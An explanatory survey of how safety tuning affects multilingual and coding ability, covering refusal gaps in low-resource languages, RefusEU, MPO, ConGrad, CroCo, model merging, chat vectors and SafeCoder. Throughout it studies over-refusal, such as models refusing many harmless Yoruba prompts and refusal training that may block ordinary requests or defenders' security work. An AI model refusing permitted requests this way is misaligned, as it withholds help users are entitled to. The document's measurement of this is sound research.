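Developers teach refusal mostly in English. In a survey cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in English usually refuses some of them in other languages too, but it makes more mistakes. It may answer a harmful request that it would have refused in English, or refuse a harmless one (over-refusal).

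Over-refusal is the error that withholds an ability from the user. But a fix for missed refusals can cause more over-refusal, so both need measuring:

missed-refusal rate = harmful requests not refused / all harmful requests

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused / all harmless requests.

Neither the missed-refusal rate nor the over-refusal rate means much alone, because a model can bring the first to zero by refusing every request and the second to zero by refusing none.

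An average over languages can hide both errors. Suppose a model gets 100 harmless questions in each of ten languages and refuses one question in each of the first nine languages but 41 in the tenth. Its average over-refusal rate is 5 percent, the same as if it refused five questions in every language. Speakers of the tenth language would still find it close to unusable.

### Both errors in low-resource languages

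The same thing happens in real models. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in the ten languages with the most text in Common Crawl, but only 43.9 percent in the six with the least. In those six languages they refused 9.8 percent of harmless prompts, which seems modest until one looks at each language:

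| Language | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful refused | Qwen2.5 7B: harmless refused | Gemma 2 9B: harmful refused | Gemma 2 9B: harmless refused | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 86.2 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | 72.7 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Burmese | 29.5 | 8.4 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 40.2 | 8.0 |
| Khmer | 31.1 | 7.0 | 74.3 | 5.4 | 44.8 | 5.2 |
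| Sinhala | 41.4 | 11.6 | 67.0 | 5.8 | 40.9 | 4.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 | 39.8 | 66.6 | 30.4 | 20.8 | 9.8 |

In Yoruba, Qwen refused harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. Its over-refusal rate was much lower in Amharic only because it refused hardly any prompts in that language, harmful or harmless. Gemma, the safest of the three models, still refused 30 percent of harmless Yoruba prompts.

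GPT-4o-mini was used to label answers as refusals. In an audit of 600 answers, its labels matched human judgments 92.5 percent of the time, and it more often mislabeled other answers as refusals than missed real ones. The true over-refusal rates may therefore be somewhat lower than reported, particularly if it counted replies such as "I don't understand" as refusals. The study also tested only finished models, so its results can't show how much of the over-refusal came from safety training.

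### Why refusal carries over only partly

Aziz and colleagues found that when a model misses a harmful request in Swahili, its internal states often still carry the information that the request is harmful. They averaged a model's internal states for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts in the ten best-resourced languages, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and a new prompt's harmfulness score is how far its state lies along that direction.

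The score also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in languages that had not been used to find the direction. In most of them, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 percent of the time. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores than those in English or German. Suppose a model tends to refuse when the score exceeds 6. If harmful prompts average 9 in English and 5 in Swahili, while harmless ones average 2 and 1, the two groups are separate in both languages, but the model still answers most harmful Swahili prompts. In Laubrock's terms, the model's sensitivity is largely intact but its criterion doesn't suit Swahili. When the researchers raised the scores, they restored many of the missing refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase.

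Lower scores should make refusals rarer, so they don't explain the refusals of harmless Yoruba prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) traces over-refusal to harmless prompts close to the boundary between what a model treats as safe and what it treats as harmful. In one example, Llama 2 7B refused a request for a humorous picture of a politician that respects the politician's rights. If a model separates harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly in Yoruba, it would treat more harmless ones as harmful. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

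Aziz and colleagues also tried to correct the criterion without retraining the models. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to decide when to adjust the harmfulness signal. Across the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, while over-refusal rose from 9.8 to 12.7 percent. This looks like a good tradeoff on average, but for Qwen in Yoruba, over-refusal rose from 39.8 to 48.6 percent.

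### RefusEU: refusal training in twelve languages

Those results come from models whose safety training is not public, but Krasnodębska and colleagues controlled the training. Their dataset, RefusEU, has harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal as the better answer and a compliant reply as the worse one. For each language, the training set has 2,889 pairs and the test set has 1,400 requests, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm.

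They started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that no longer refused reliably, so that earlier safety training would not obscure the effect of their own. They then ran DPO on different mixes of languages. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer:

| Training data | Pairs | 8B: six high-resource languages | 8B: six others | 70B: six high-resource languages | 70B: six others |
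|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| High-resource only | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The others are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which all have far more text than Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues count Polish as high-resource.

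Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only safety training does not make a model safe in other languages. After English-only training, their 70B model still gave unsafe answers to 19.8 percent of Slovenian requests and 13.5 percent of Slovak ones, compared with 1.5 and 0.7 percent after balanced training on all twelve languages. Their 8B results do not support the conclusion. The paper describes balanced training as the best for both sizes, but its table shows that the 8B model gave unsafe answers less often after English-only training, averaging 2.52 percent compared with 3.52 percent after balanced training.

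The 70B comparison also changes both the language mix and the amount of data, since the balanced set has twelve times as many pairs. Quantity is probably not the whole explanation, because the high-resource set was six times the size of the English one and still left Slovenian at 11.1 percent. A multilingual set of 2,889 pairs would have separated the two effects.

English was the best single language to train on. The researchers trained the 8B model separately on each of the twelve languages, using the same number of pairs for each. The average rate of unsafe answers was 2.5 percent after training on English and about 21 percent after training on Latvian.

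### What Global MMLU missed

To check for an alignment tax, Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the models on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in nine of their study's languages plus Chinese and Korean. Balanced training lowered the 8B model's average from 52.35 to 52.04 percent and the 70B model's from 72.97 to 72.73 percent. English-only training changed the averages even less. This is good evidence that refusal training did not erase factual knowledge in the languages tested, which did not include Slovak, Slovenian or Latvian.

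Like other multiple-choice tests, though, Global MMLU can't detect unnatural Lithuanian, answers in the wrong language or refusals of ordinary requests. Before DPO, about 91 percent of the 8B model's answers to the harmful test requests were in the user's language, but the share fell below 70 percent after either English-only or balanced training. In Slovak, English-only training lowered it from 73.8 to 23.4 percent. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language.

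Some of the 8B model's safety therefore came from answers many users could not read, since a refusal in the wrong language still counts as safe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is an extreme case. It gave unsafe answers less than 2 percent of the time in every language, but answered in the user's language only 17 percent of the time. It almost always gave the same short refusal in English.

The researchers also wrote 50 harmless prompts per language, asking for things like a rephrased sentence or a polite request. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency and correctness (whether they did what the prompt asked). After balanced training, the 70B model's average fluency rose from 4.19 to 4.51, but its correctness in the six less-resourced languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31. In Latvian, correctness fell from 4.04 to 2.58.

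A model that had started refusing harmless requests would show this pattern, because a refusal can be fluent and still not rephrase the sentence. The training data could cause such over-refusal, since every better answer in RefusEU is a refusal. In a manual check of 100 German pairs, only 57 of the worse answers were clearly dangerous, so the model was often trained to prefer a refusal to a fairly innocent reply. But the researchers did not measure over-refusal, and the ratings are weak evidence by themselves because they come from one judge and few prompts. For the 8B model before DPO, the fluency and correctness scores are also identical in all six less-resourced languages, which suggests a copying error in the tables.

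### MPO: matching the English preference for safe answers

Developers can try to combine safety with multilingual skill by merging models, but Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, change the training objective instead. They begin by measuring how strongly a model favors a safe answer over an unsafe one to the same harmful request:

reward gap = log π( safe answer | x ) / tokens in the safe answer − log π( unsafe answer | x ) / tokens in the unsafe answer.

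In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap in per-token log-probability between safe and unsafe answers was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. This means a token in the safe answer was typically about 4.9 times as probable as one in the unsafe answer in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. The model gave bad answers to 9 percent of the harmful requests in English and 57 percent in Swahili.

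MPO trains the model to reproduce the English gap in each target language:

loss = ( β · gap in the target language − gap in English )² + ‖ h − h_start ‖².

The English gap comes from the starting model and stays fixed. With β = 1, a Swahili pair with a gap of 0.05 and an English gap of 1.58 adds about 2.3 to the first term. This contribution falls to zero when the Swahili gap reaches 1.58 and rises again if the gap grows further. DPO has no such stopping point, because widening the difference between the two answers always lowers its loss. In the second term, h is the trained model's internal state at the end of an English prompt and h_start is the starting model's, so the loss grows if the representation of English changes.

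One study made 700 pairs from 100 English requests and their machine translations into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. It then tested Llama 3.1 8B on 315 harmful requests in six languages. The average rate of bad answers fell from 31.9 percent to 14.7 percent with DPO and 6.0 percent with MPO. In Swahili, DPO made almost no difference (37.8 to 37.1 percent), while MPO lowered the rate to 10.8 percent.

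These rates include irrelevant answers as well as unsafe ones. Qwen2.5 7B's rate in Swahili was 98.1 percent, partly because it often produced text unrelated to the request. MPO only lowered the rate to 92.4 percent. A model that can barely follow instructions in Swahili needs to get better at the language before it can refuse sensibly.

MPO had little effect on general ability. In this table, each pair of numbers gives the scores before and after training:

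| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: English | Llama 3.1 8B: other languages | Gemma 2 9B: English | Gemma 2 9B: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench conversations (out of 10) | 7.31 / 7.25 | 4.81 / 4.92 | 7.71 / 7.83 | 6.60 / 6.63 |
| MMLU exams (%) | 67.7 / 67.1 | 45.4 / 44.7 | 73.4 / 73.4 | 56.0 / 55.9 |
| MGSM math (%) | 88.0 / 88.0 | 40.1 / 44.7 | 90.0 / 90.8 | 72.9 / 74.8 |

Llama's math gain outside English came almost entirely from Swahili, where its score rose from 40.8 to 53.6 percent. Its Bengali score fell slightly, from 12.4 to 12.0 percent.

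When Zhao and colleagues set the target gap to a fixed value of 2.0 instead of using the English gap, Llama became even safer, giving bad answers 2.1 percent of the time. But its conversation score in Arabic fell from 5.43 to 3.43, while its English score fell only from 7.31 to 7.04. Excessive safety training can therefore harm performance in other languages much more than in English, and a developer who tested only in English would hardly notice.

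### Skill lost in Bengali and Swahili

The clearest loss of skill appeared in the methods that Zhao and colleagues compared with MPO. They trained Gemma 2 9B on the same 700 safety pairs with each method and gave it 250 math problems per language:

| Training method | English | Chinese | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 77.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |
| SFT | 89.6 | 79.2 | 43.6 | 63.6 |
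| CPO | 90.4 | 79.2 | 46.0 | 68.0 |
| ORPO | 90.4 | 80.0 | 49.6 | 65.2 |
| DPO | 89.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 73.6 |
| MPO | 90.8 | 80.4 | 70.0 | 74.0 |

After SFT, Gemma solved 56 fewer Bengali problems, more than chance would explain, while its English and Chinese scores hardly changed. SFT, CPO and ORPO lowered the Bengali and Swahili scores most. CPO and ORPO are preference methods, but like SFT they also train the model to imitate the better answer, so all three trained it to imitate machine-translated refusals. This fits the Norwegian experiment, in which imitating translations harmed fluency more than on-policy training did.

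However, SFT on translations of the same requests raised Llama's Swahili math score from 40.8 to 54.0 percent. The cause of Gemma's decline in Bengali is unclear from the scores. Gemma may have become worse at math in Bengali, or training on refusals may have led it to refuse some problems or skip the working that helps it reach the right answer.

Over-refusal would have been easier to identify if the researchers had tested for it directly, but few multilingual tests exist. Pan and colleagues describe their MORBench as the first large-scale one. It has 8,400 prompts that look harmful but are not, covering 12 topics in English, Chinese, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese, none of which is a low-resource language. Pan and colleagues chose prompts near models' safety boundaries, so refusal rates on them will be higher than in ordinary use. A model wrote the original prompts separately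 in each language, so a higher refusal rate in Japanese than in French could be due to the prompts rather than the language.

The rates from Aziz and colleagues are the best evidence for low-resource languages, but they describe finished models. Neither the RefusEU nor the MPO experiments measured over-refusal before and after safety training, so it is unknown how many of Qwen's refusals of harmless Yoruba prompts were caused by that training.

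## Keeping multilingual skill through data balance, self-generated data and merging

A developer who wants to protect a model's other languages can change how often each language appears in the training data, train the model on its own answers, or merge models that already have the needed skills. The choice depends largely on what the developer has, since balancing requires data in each language, training on the model's own answers requires a way to score them, and merging requires only the models' weights.

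### Giving small languages a larger share

If developers draw training examples at random, a language with few examples hardly ever comes up. Temperature sampling corrects for this by drawing from language i with probability

p_i = n_i^(1/T) / Σ n_j^(1/T), summed over all languages j.

Here n_i is the number of examples in language i. At T = 1, each language's share of training matches its share of the data. A higher T makes the shares more equal, just as a higher temperature spreads out token probabilities during text generation.

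Tülu's SFT data, for example, had 1,146,844 examples in English, 23,293 in Korean and 71 in Bengali. If these were the only languages and a developer drew 100,000 examples, the result would be:

| T | English | Korean | Bengali | Average uses of each Bengali example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.006% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 86.9% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 10 |
| 5 | 62.4% | 28.6% | 9.0% | 127 |

Temperature sampling takes almost no effort, but it can't create new Bengali text. A model that saw the same 71 examples 127 times each would probably memorize them without learning much about writing Bengali. A high T also takes examples away from English, but this doesn't necessarily hurt English performance, which improved more with Dang and colleagues' five-language online training than with their English-only version.

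### Dropping pairs that conflict across languages

Training on one language can also undo what a model learned from another, even when the data is well balanced. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *CONGRAD* by filtering out preference pairs that would change the weights in conflicting directions.

Each pair produces a gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. The researchers keep a running average of the resulting changes for each language, and two languages conflict if the dot product of their averages is negative. Suppose a model has only two weights, which German pairs would change by (2, 1) and Korean pairs by (−1, 1). The dot product is 2 · (−1) + 1 · 1 = −1, so they conflict. The method then removes the part of the German change g that opposes the Korean change k:

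g − ( g · k / ‖k‖² ) · k = (2, 1) + ½ · (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5).

The corrected German change no longer conflicts with the Korean one. The same correction turns the Korean change into (−0.6, 1.2), and adding the two corrected changes gives a shared direction of (0.9, 2.7). In the next round of training, ConGrad keeps the half of each language's pairs whose changes align most closely with the shared direction.

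The method needs prompts but no human judgments. In each of five rounds, the model writes four answers to every prompt and scores them itself, and DPO trains on the best and worst. The researchers used 1,000 prompts, 100 in each of ten languages, and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the original models'. These are the average win rates from each method's best round:

| Pairs used for training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
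|---|---|---|
| All | 66.5 | 59.5 |
| Random half | 66.3 | 58.0 |
| Half with the largest difference in score | 70.6 | 67.7 |
| Half chosen by ConGrad | 72.6 | 68.6 |

ConGrad did best, but choosing pairs with a large difference in score gave most of the same benefit without comparing gradients. The results are therefore stronger evidence that removing doubtful pairs helps than that conflict between languages is the main problem. Languages also seem to have helped each other at least as much as they interfered. Llama models trained on 1,000 prompts in a single language averaged 66.1, about the same as the joint model trained on all pairs with only 100 prompts per language.

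On translated exam questions from Global MMLU, Llama scored 48.7 percent before training, 48.9 after five rounds with ConGrad and 49.5 after five rounds with all pairs, so there was no alignment tax for ConGrad to remove. ConGrad's benefit was a higher win rate with the judge, including in Hindi, Vietnamese and Russian, which were not in the training data. In Hindi, the final win rate was 73.8 percent with ConGrad and 65.0 with all pairs.

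ConGrad's main drawback is that it must calculate a gradient for every candidate pair before training on any of them. It also doesn't prevent overtraining, since Gemma's win rate fell from 68.6 to 64.7 percent in the fifth round.

### Training on the model's own answers

In the Norwegian experiment, a model trained on its own answers wrote more fluently than one trained to imitate translations. *CroCo* applies DPO to the model's own answers in more languages, using a reward model trained only on English preferences.

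The researchers took 20,000 English prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data and machine-translated them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The model being trained writes 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the better one in a DPO pair. The worse one is the answer whose score comes closest to

average score − 2 · standard deviation.

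If the answers average 5 points with a standard deviation of 3, the target is −1. Earlier work in English found that answers near this point make better training pairs than the lowest-scoring ones.

Generating the answers takes the most compute. Zhang (2026) reports in *Contrastive Self-Distillation for Multilingual Preference Tuning* that this step took about ten hours for 20,000 prompts on one machine with eight data-center processors. At that rate, all seven languages would take about 70 hours.

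The researchers tested EuroLLM 9B and the three-billion-parameter Tiny Aya on reading, knowledge, commonsense and grammar tests from EuroEval. The table shows the average change in score across the seven languages after training on all of them together:

| Training | EuroLLM 9B | Tiny Aya 3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the dataset's answers and their translations | −6.3 | −7.5 |
| SFT on the model's own best answers | 0.0 | −7.4 |
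| DPO on pairs of the model's own answers | +0.4 | +0.1 |

DPO avoided the large losses from SFT but hardly raised the scores. According to the paper's text, Tiny Aya gained in 11 of 14 comparisons, but the paper's table shows gains in only seven. In Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the training data, EuroLLM lost 5.2 to 8.2 points with SFT on the dataset's answers and gained 0.2 to 0.5 with DPO.

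The comparison between SFT and DPO is not entirely fair because the SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times higher, and larger training steps can cause more forgetting. The SFT runs can still be compared with each other. EuroLLM lost 6.3 points when fine-tuned on the dataset's answers and 6.8 when fine-tuned on Tiny Aya's best answers, but nothing when fine-tuned on its own. These results are better evidence than the SFT-DPO comparison that self-generated text protects a model's existing skills.

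With DPO, the source of the answers mattered much less. EuroLLM's average gain was 0.4 points with its own answers and 0.2 with Tiny Aya's. *CroCo* concludes that the gains depend on whether a model wrote the answers itself, regardless of their quality. But Tiny Aya is a third of EuroLLM's size, so its answers may have been worse. Training EuroLLM on a stronger model's answers would help separate the two explanations.

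The improvement is clearer in open-ended writing. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the judge, the DPO version of EuroLLM beat the original in all seven languages, with length-adjusted win rates of 53.8 to 58.4 percent. Tiny Aya's were 55.5 to 66.3 percent, but a second judge, Magistral Small, slightly preferred the original Tiny Aya in Danish and English. Versions of EuroLLM trained separately for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh also beat the original.

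All these languages use the Latin script, and no people rated the answers, so the study doesn't show whether the writing became more natural to native speakers or whether the method works as well in Hindi or Korean. The method also helped less in Danish when the model kept writing new answers during training. Dang and colleagues had found the opposite, but the Danish test covered only one language and used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

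### Using an English-tuned model as the judge

A team without a suitable reward model may be able to get its scores from a model that has had DPO in English. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, score each answer y by how much DPO changed its probability:

reward = β · log( π(y | English prompt) / π_ref(y | English prompt) ) − α · length of y.

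Here π is the English DPO model, π_ref is the model before DPO, and α sets the penalty for long answers. To score a Russian answer, the researchers use the English version of the prompt and add an instruction to reply in Russian.

Suppose DPO raised an answer's log-probability from −210 to −200. With β = 0.1, its reward before the length penalty is 1. Another answer whose log-probability fell from −188 to −190 has a reward of −0.2, even though the model is still more likely to write it than the first answer. The reward depends on how much preference training changed an answer's log-probability, so an answer doesn't score well just because it was already probable.

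The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B already trained with SFT and DPO on public English data. The model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, and the researchers trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. After two rounds, its average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 13.7 to 26.4 percent. Its answers also became about a third longer, and the length-adjusted win rate rose less, from 12.3 to 18.2 percent. On the length-adjusted measure, English gained 4.0 points and the other languages gained between 5.6 and 7.8, so the gap between them narrowed. Average scores on translated versions of four benchmarks did not fall.

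When non-English answers were scored against the English prompt, GPT-4o agreed with the rankings about 65 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 56 percent when the prompt was in the same language as the answer, and to 47 percent, no better than guessing, when the model first translated the answer into English.

The method works less well when the model can barely write the language. In a separate experiment without length adjustment, the win rate rose from 4.4 to 14.1 percent in Bengali but only from 3.4 to 6.3 percent in Swahili. The method also needs the checkpoint from before DPO, which developers don't always release.

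*CroCo* reports that a model trained this way scored up to ten points below EuroLLM. However, the two were built on different base models, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better.

### Making answers agree across languages

A model may know a fact when asked in English but choose another answer when asked in Swahili. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, address this with direct consistency optimization (DCO). It trains on the model's own probabilities for a set of candidate answers in both languages. For an answer in English, the target is

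new English probability ∝ old English probability · ( old Swahili probability of the same answer )^β.

The Swahili target has the same form, with the languages reversed and its own value of β. Suppose the model is choosing between Rome and Paris as the capital of Italy, and gives Rome 90 percent in English but only 40 percent in Swahili. With both values of β set to 1, the products are 0.36 for Rome and 0.06 for Paris, which normalize to a target of 86 percent for Rome in both languages.

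A developer can protect English by giving it a smaller β. With β = ½ for English and 2 for Swahili, the target for Rome becomes 88 percent in English and 98 percent in Swahili. The developer has to supply translated prompts and candidate answers but doesn't have to mark which answers are correct. But a confident mistake in English can spread to Swahili in the same way.

The evaluation used three question sets covering a total of 26 languages. In one experiment, five models were trained on exam questions in 12 languages at once. A measure of how similarly the models ranked answers across languages rose by 2.7 to 10.6 points. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 9.6 points outside English and by 0.4 to 7.5 points in English. DPO raised accuracy at least as much in almost every case, but it trained on the correct answers.

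English scores fell in some other experiments. On commonsense questions, Qwen2.5 14B gained 4.7 points in other languages but lost 2.5 points in English, from a starting score of 87.0. All these tests are multiple-choice, so they don't show whether DCO affects a model's writing.

### Merging instead of mixing

Merging separately trained models avoids having to find one good data mixture. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared merging with mixing on an early version of Aya 23 8B. They trained one model on general instructions and another on safety examples in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, then merged them. They also trained a single model on a mixture they label 15 percent safety data.

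They tried four merging methods. Linear merging takes a weighted average of the models' weights. SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, which keeps the size of the result closer to that of the originals. TIES discards small changes and averages only those that agree in direction. DARE-TIES first removes some changes at random and then applies TIES.

In the table, harm is the percentage change in harmful answers compared with Aya 23. The win rate is also against Aya 23, with GPT-4 as the judge.

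| Model | SFT: harm | SFT: win rate | DPO: harm | DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed data | −56.6 | 67.4 | −54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | −64.4 | 64.8 | −68.2 | 75.0 |
| Linear merge | −49.1 | 76.0 | −48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | −58.2 | 72.6 | −57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | −45.2 | 74.9 | −65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES merge | −56.1 | 70.0 | −55.9 | 78.5 |

On average, the merged DPO models beat the mixed-data model by 2.8 points in win rate and 2.2 points in harm reduction. The paper's text describes these as gains over the base model, but they match the table's differences from the mixed-data model. The merged SFT models gained about 6 points in win rate, but their harm reduction was 4.6 points smaller.

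The DPO results support merging less than these averages suggest. The model trained only on safety data beat the mixed-data model on both measures. It also reduced harm more than any merged model, and its win rate was only 3.5 points below that of the best merge. The researchers searched for good merging weights but used one fixed data mixture as their main baseline, which may have favored merging.

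Merging reduced performance in some languages. Among the DPO models, the linearly merged model was about 25 percent worse on safety in English than the model trained on mixed data, and the TIES model was 14.5 percent worse on general quality in English. Among the SFT models, TIES increased harmful answers in Spanish by around 16 percent. The merged models still beat Aya 23 in more than half of comparisons in every language.

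Aakanksha and colleagues also trained a separate SFT model for each of six languages and merged them with TIES. Compared with one model trained on all six languages, the merged model reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more and had a win rate up to 3.8 points higher. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better than merging all six, by about 2 points on safety and 6 on quality, which suggests that adding more languages caused some interference.

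### Adding English alignment to a model in another language

Merging can also transfer alignment from English to another language without any alignment data in that language. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, started with a version of Llama 2 that had further pretraining in Traditional Chinese. They then added the difference between Meta's English chat model and the original base model:

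θ_new = θ_Chinese + ( θ_chat − θ_base ).

The difference in parentheses is the chat vector, a task vector for alignment training. If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in the chat model and 0.47 in the Chinese model, its new value is 0.53. The researchers compared this method with SFT on about 80,000 Chinese examples. GPT-4 rated the quality of the answers, and GPT-3.5 judged their safety.

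| Added to the Chinese Llama 2 13B | Quality (out of 10) | Unsafe answers to prompts about insults |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese SFT | 6.13 | 66.0% |
| Chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% |
| Both | 7.37 | 7.5% |

In a smaller version of the model, the chat vector also preserved English much better than Chinese SFT did. On English questions, Meta's chat model scored 7.91, the Chinese model with the chat vector scored 7.04, and the one with Chinese SFT scored 1.64. A model could also score that low by replying to English questions in Chinese, so we cannot conclude that the SFT model had lost its English.

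Adding the chat vector can make a model answer in English instead of the target language. With the vector added, Chinese-LLaMA 13B gave only 20.9 percent of its answers to safety prompts in Chinese. Halving the vector raised this to 99.9 percent, but the quality score fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and unsafe answers to prompts about insults rose from 2.5 to 47.5 percent. The half-strength vector worked well only in a version that also had Chinese SFT. That version answered entirely in Chinese, with a quality score of 7.89 and 1.5 percent unsafe answers.

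Adding tokens for a language creates another obstacle, because it changes the size of the layers that read and write tokens. For Breeze, a version of Mistral with a different vocabulary, Huang and colleagues left those layers out of the calculation and added the rest at half strength. The resulting model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own instruction-tuned version. These 2023 results come from automatic judges, so they are better evidence that the transfer is possible than of how well it works in current models.

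### Choosing with native data, a judge or only weights

A team with native data should start with it, because the other methods add no local knowledge and can't reliably teach natural phrasing that the model lacks. Temperature sampling can give these data a larger share of the training mix, but the team should keep the temperature T low enough that training doesn't repeat the same few examples dozens of times.

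Even a few native preference judgments may help. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, use preference data from other languages to find starting weights that adapt quickly to a new language. They report that, with only 100 preference examples in the target language, this improves win rates by up to 33.4 percent over other methods.

If a team has only a judge model, its best option is DPO on the answers of the model being trained, provided that model already writes the language reasonably well. The team should first compare the judge's rankings of a sample of answers with those of a few native speakers, since using a judge that disagrees with them will train the model in the wrong direction.

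A team that has only model weights can try a chat vector if someone has already pretrained a version of the same base model further in the team's language. The team should test the vector at several strengths and check the language, quality and safety of the answers at each one.

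## Code generation and security work after safety tuning

Lost coding skill is easier to measure than lost fluency because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. But ordinary coding tests can miss other losses. Training a model to write secure code can lead it to leave out part of what the programmer asked for, and training it to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse to help people who defend computer systems.

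### Coding scores before and after alignment

Ordinary instruction tuning usually improves a model's first attempt at a program. He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, tested six base models before and after SFT on general instruction data with no particular focus on security. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems with tests that a correct program must pass. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after SFT, with one attempt and with ten.

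| Model | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, ten attempts | MBPP, one attempt | MBPP, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 14.9 / 20.4 | 26.0 / 33.9 | 20.3 / 24.2 | 37.9 / 40.2 |
| StarCoder 3B | 21.2 / 30.7 | 39.0 / 50.7 | 29.2 / 31.9 | 48.8 / 46.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 28.6 / 36.8 | 54.1 / 53.9 | 35.9 / 37.8 | 54.9 / 48.9 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 51.2 / 48.3 | 74.5 / 73.9 | 40.3 / 32.0 | 56.3 / 54.0 |
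| Llama 2 7B | 13.4 / 13.3 | 26.6 / 28.0 | 17.6 / 19.5 | 37.4 / 37.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.2 / 35.2 | 52.8 / 60.4 | 31.9 / 35.3 | 51.9 / 51.3 |

Phi-2 got worse on all four measures, and Llama 2 hardly changed. On MBPP, five of the six models did better with one attempt, but five also did worse with ten. SFT seems to have improved the typical answer while slightly narrowing the range of solutions the models produce over repeated attempts. CodeLlama also got worse outside programming, and its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 39.8 to 27.1 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

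The previous experiment did not isolate the effect of safety training. The closest evidence comes from *PurpCode*, in which Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 14B to write secure code and refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. The model's score rose from 79.9 to 82.4 percent on a stricter version of HumanEval and fell from 68.5 to 66.4 percent on a stricter version of MBPP. The gain amounts to four of HumanEval's 164 problems, so the results are best read as no clear change. However, the training data also included tens of thousands of ordinary programming problems, which probably protected the model's coding ability. The experiment shows that developers can align a model without a clear loss of coding ability, but it does not show what refusal training would do on its own.

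### How secure-code training works

A program can pass all its tests and still be easy to attack. For example, a website's search box may return the right results but also run any commands a visitor types into it. Programmers classify such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog, and look for them with scanners such as CodeQL, which examine code without running it.

SafeCoder, a method from He and colleagues, trains on pairs of programs that differ only in security. To find these pairs, the researchers searched 145 million changes to public projects on GitHub. Keyword searches and other simple filters left 150,000 changes that might be security fixes, and CodeQL could analyze 25,000 of them. It confirmed 1,211 fixes, which the researchers reduced to 465 by removing surplus examples of two common flaws. GPT-4 then wrote an instruction for each pair, describing what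 both versions do without mentioning security.

One pair creates an encryption key. The flawed version uses 1,024 bits, which is too short to be safe, and the secure version uses 2,048. SafeCoder trains on both versions with

secure loss = − Σ m_t · log p( token t of the secure program )

flaw loss = − Σ m_t · log( 1 − p( token t of the flawed program ) ).

The mask m_t is 1 where the two programs differ and 0 everywhere else, so only the tokens that differ add to either loss. Suppose each number is a single token, and the model gives "2048" a probability of 20 percent and "1024" a probability of 70 percent. The two losses are 1.61 and 1.20. If training changes the probabilities to 90 and 5 percent, the losses fall to 0.11 and 0.05. SafeCoder mixes these pairs with ordinary instruction data, so the model learns to follow instructions and avoid flaws in the same run.

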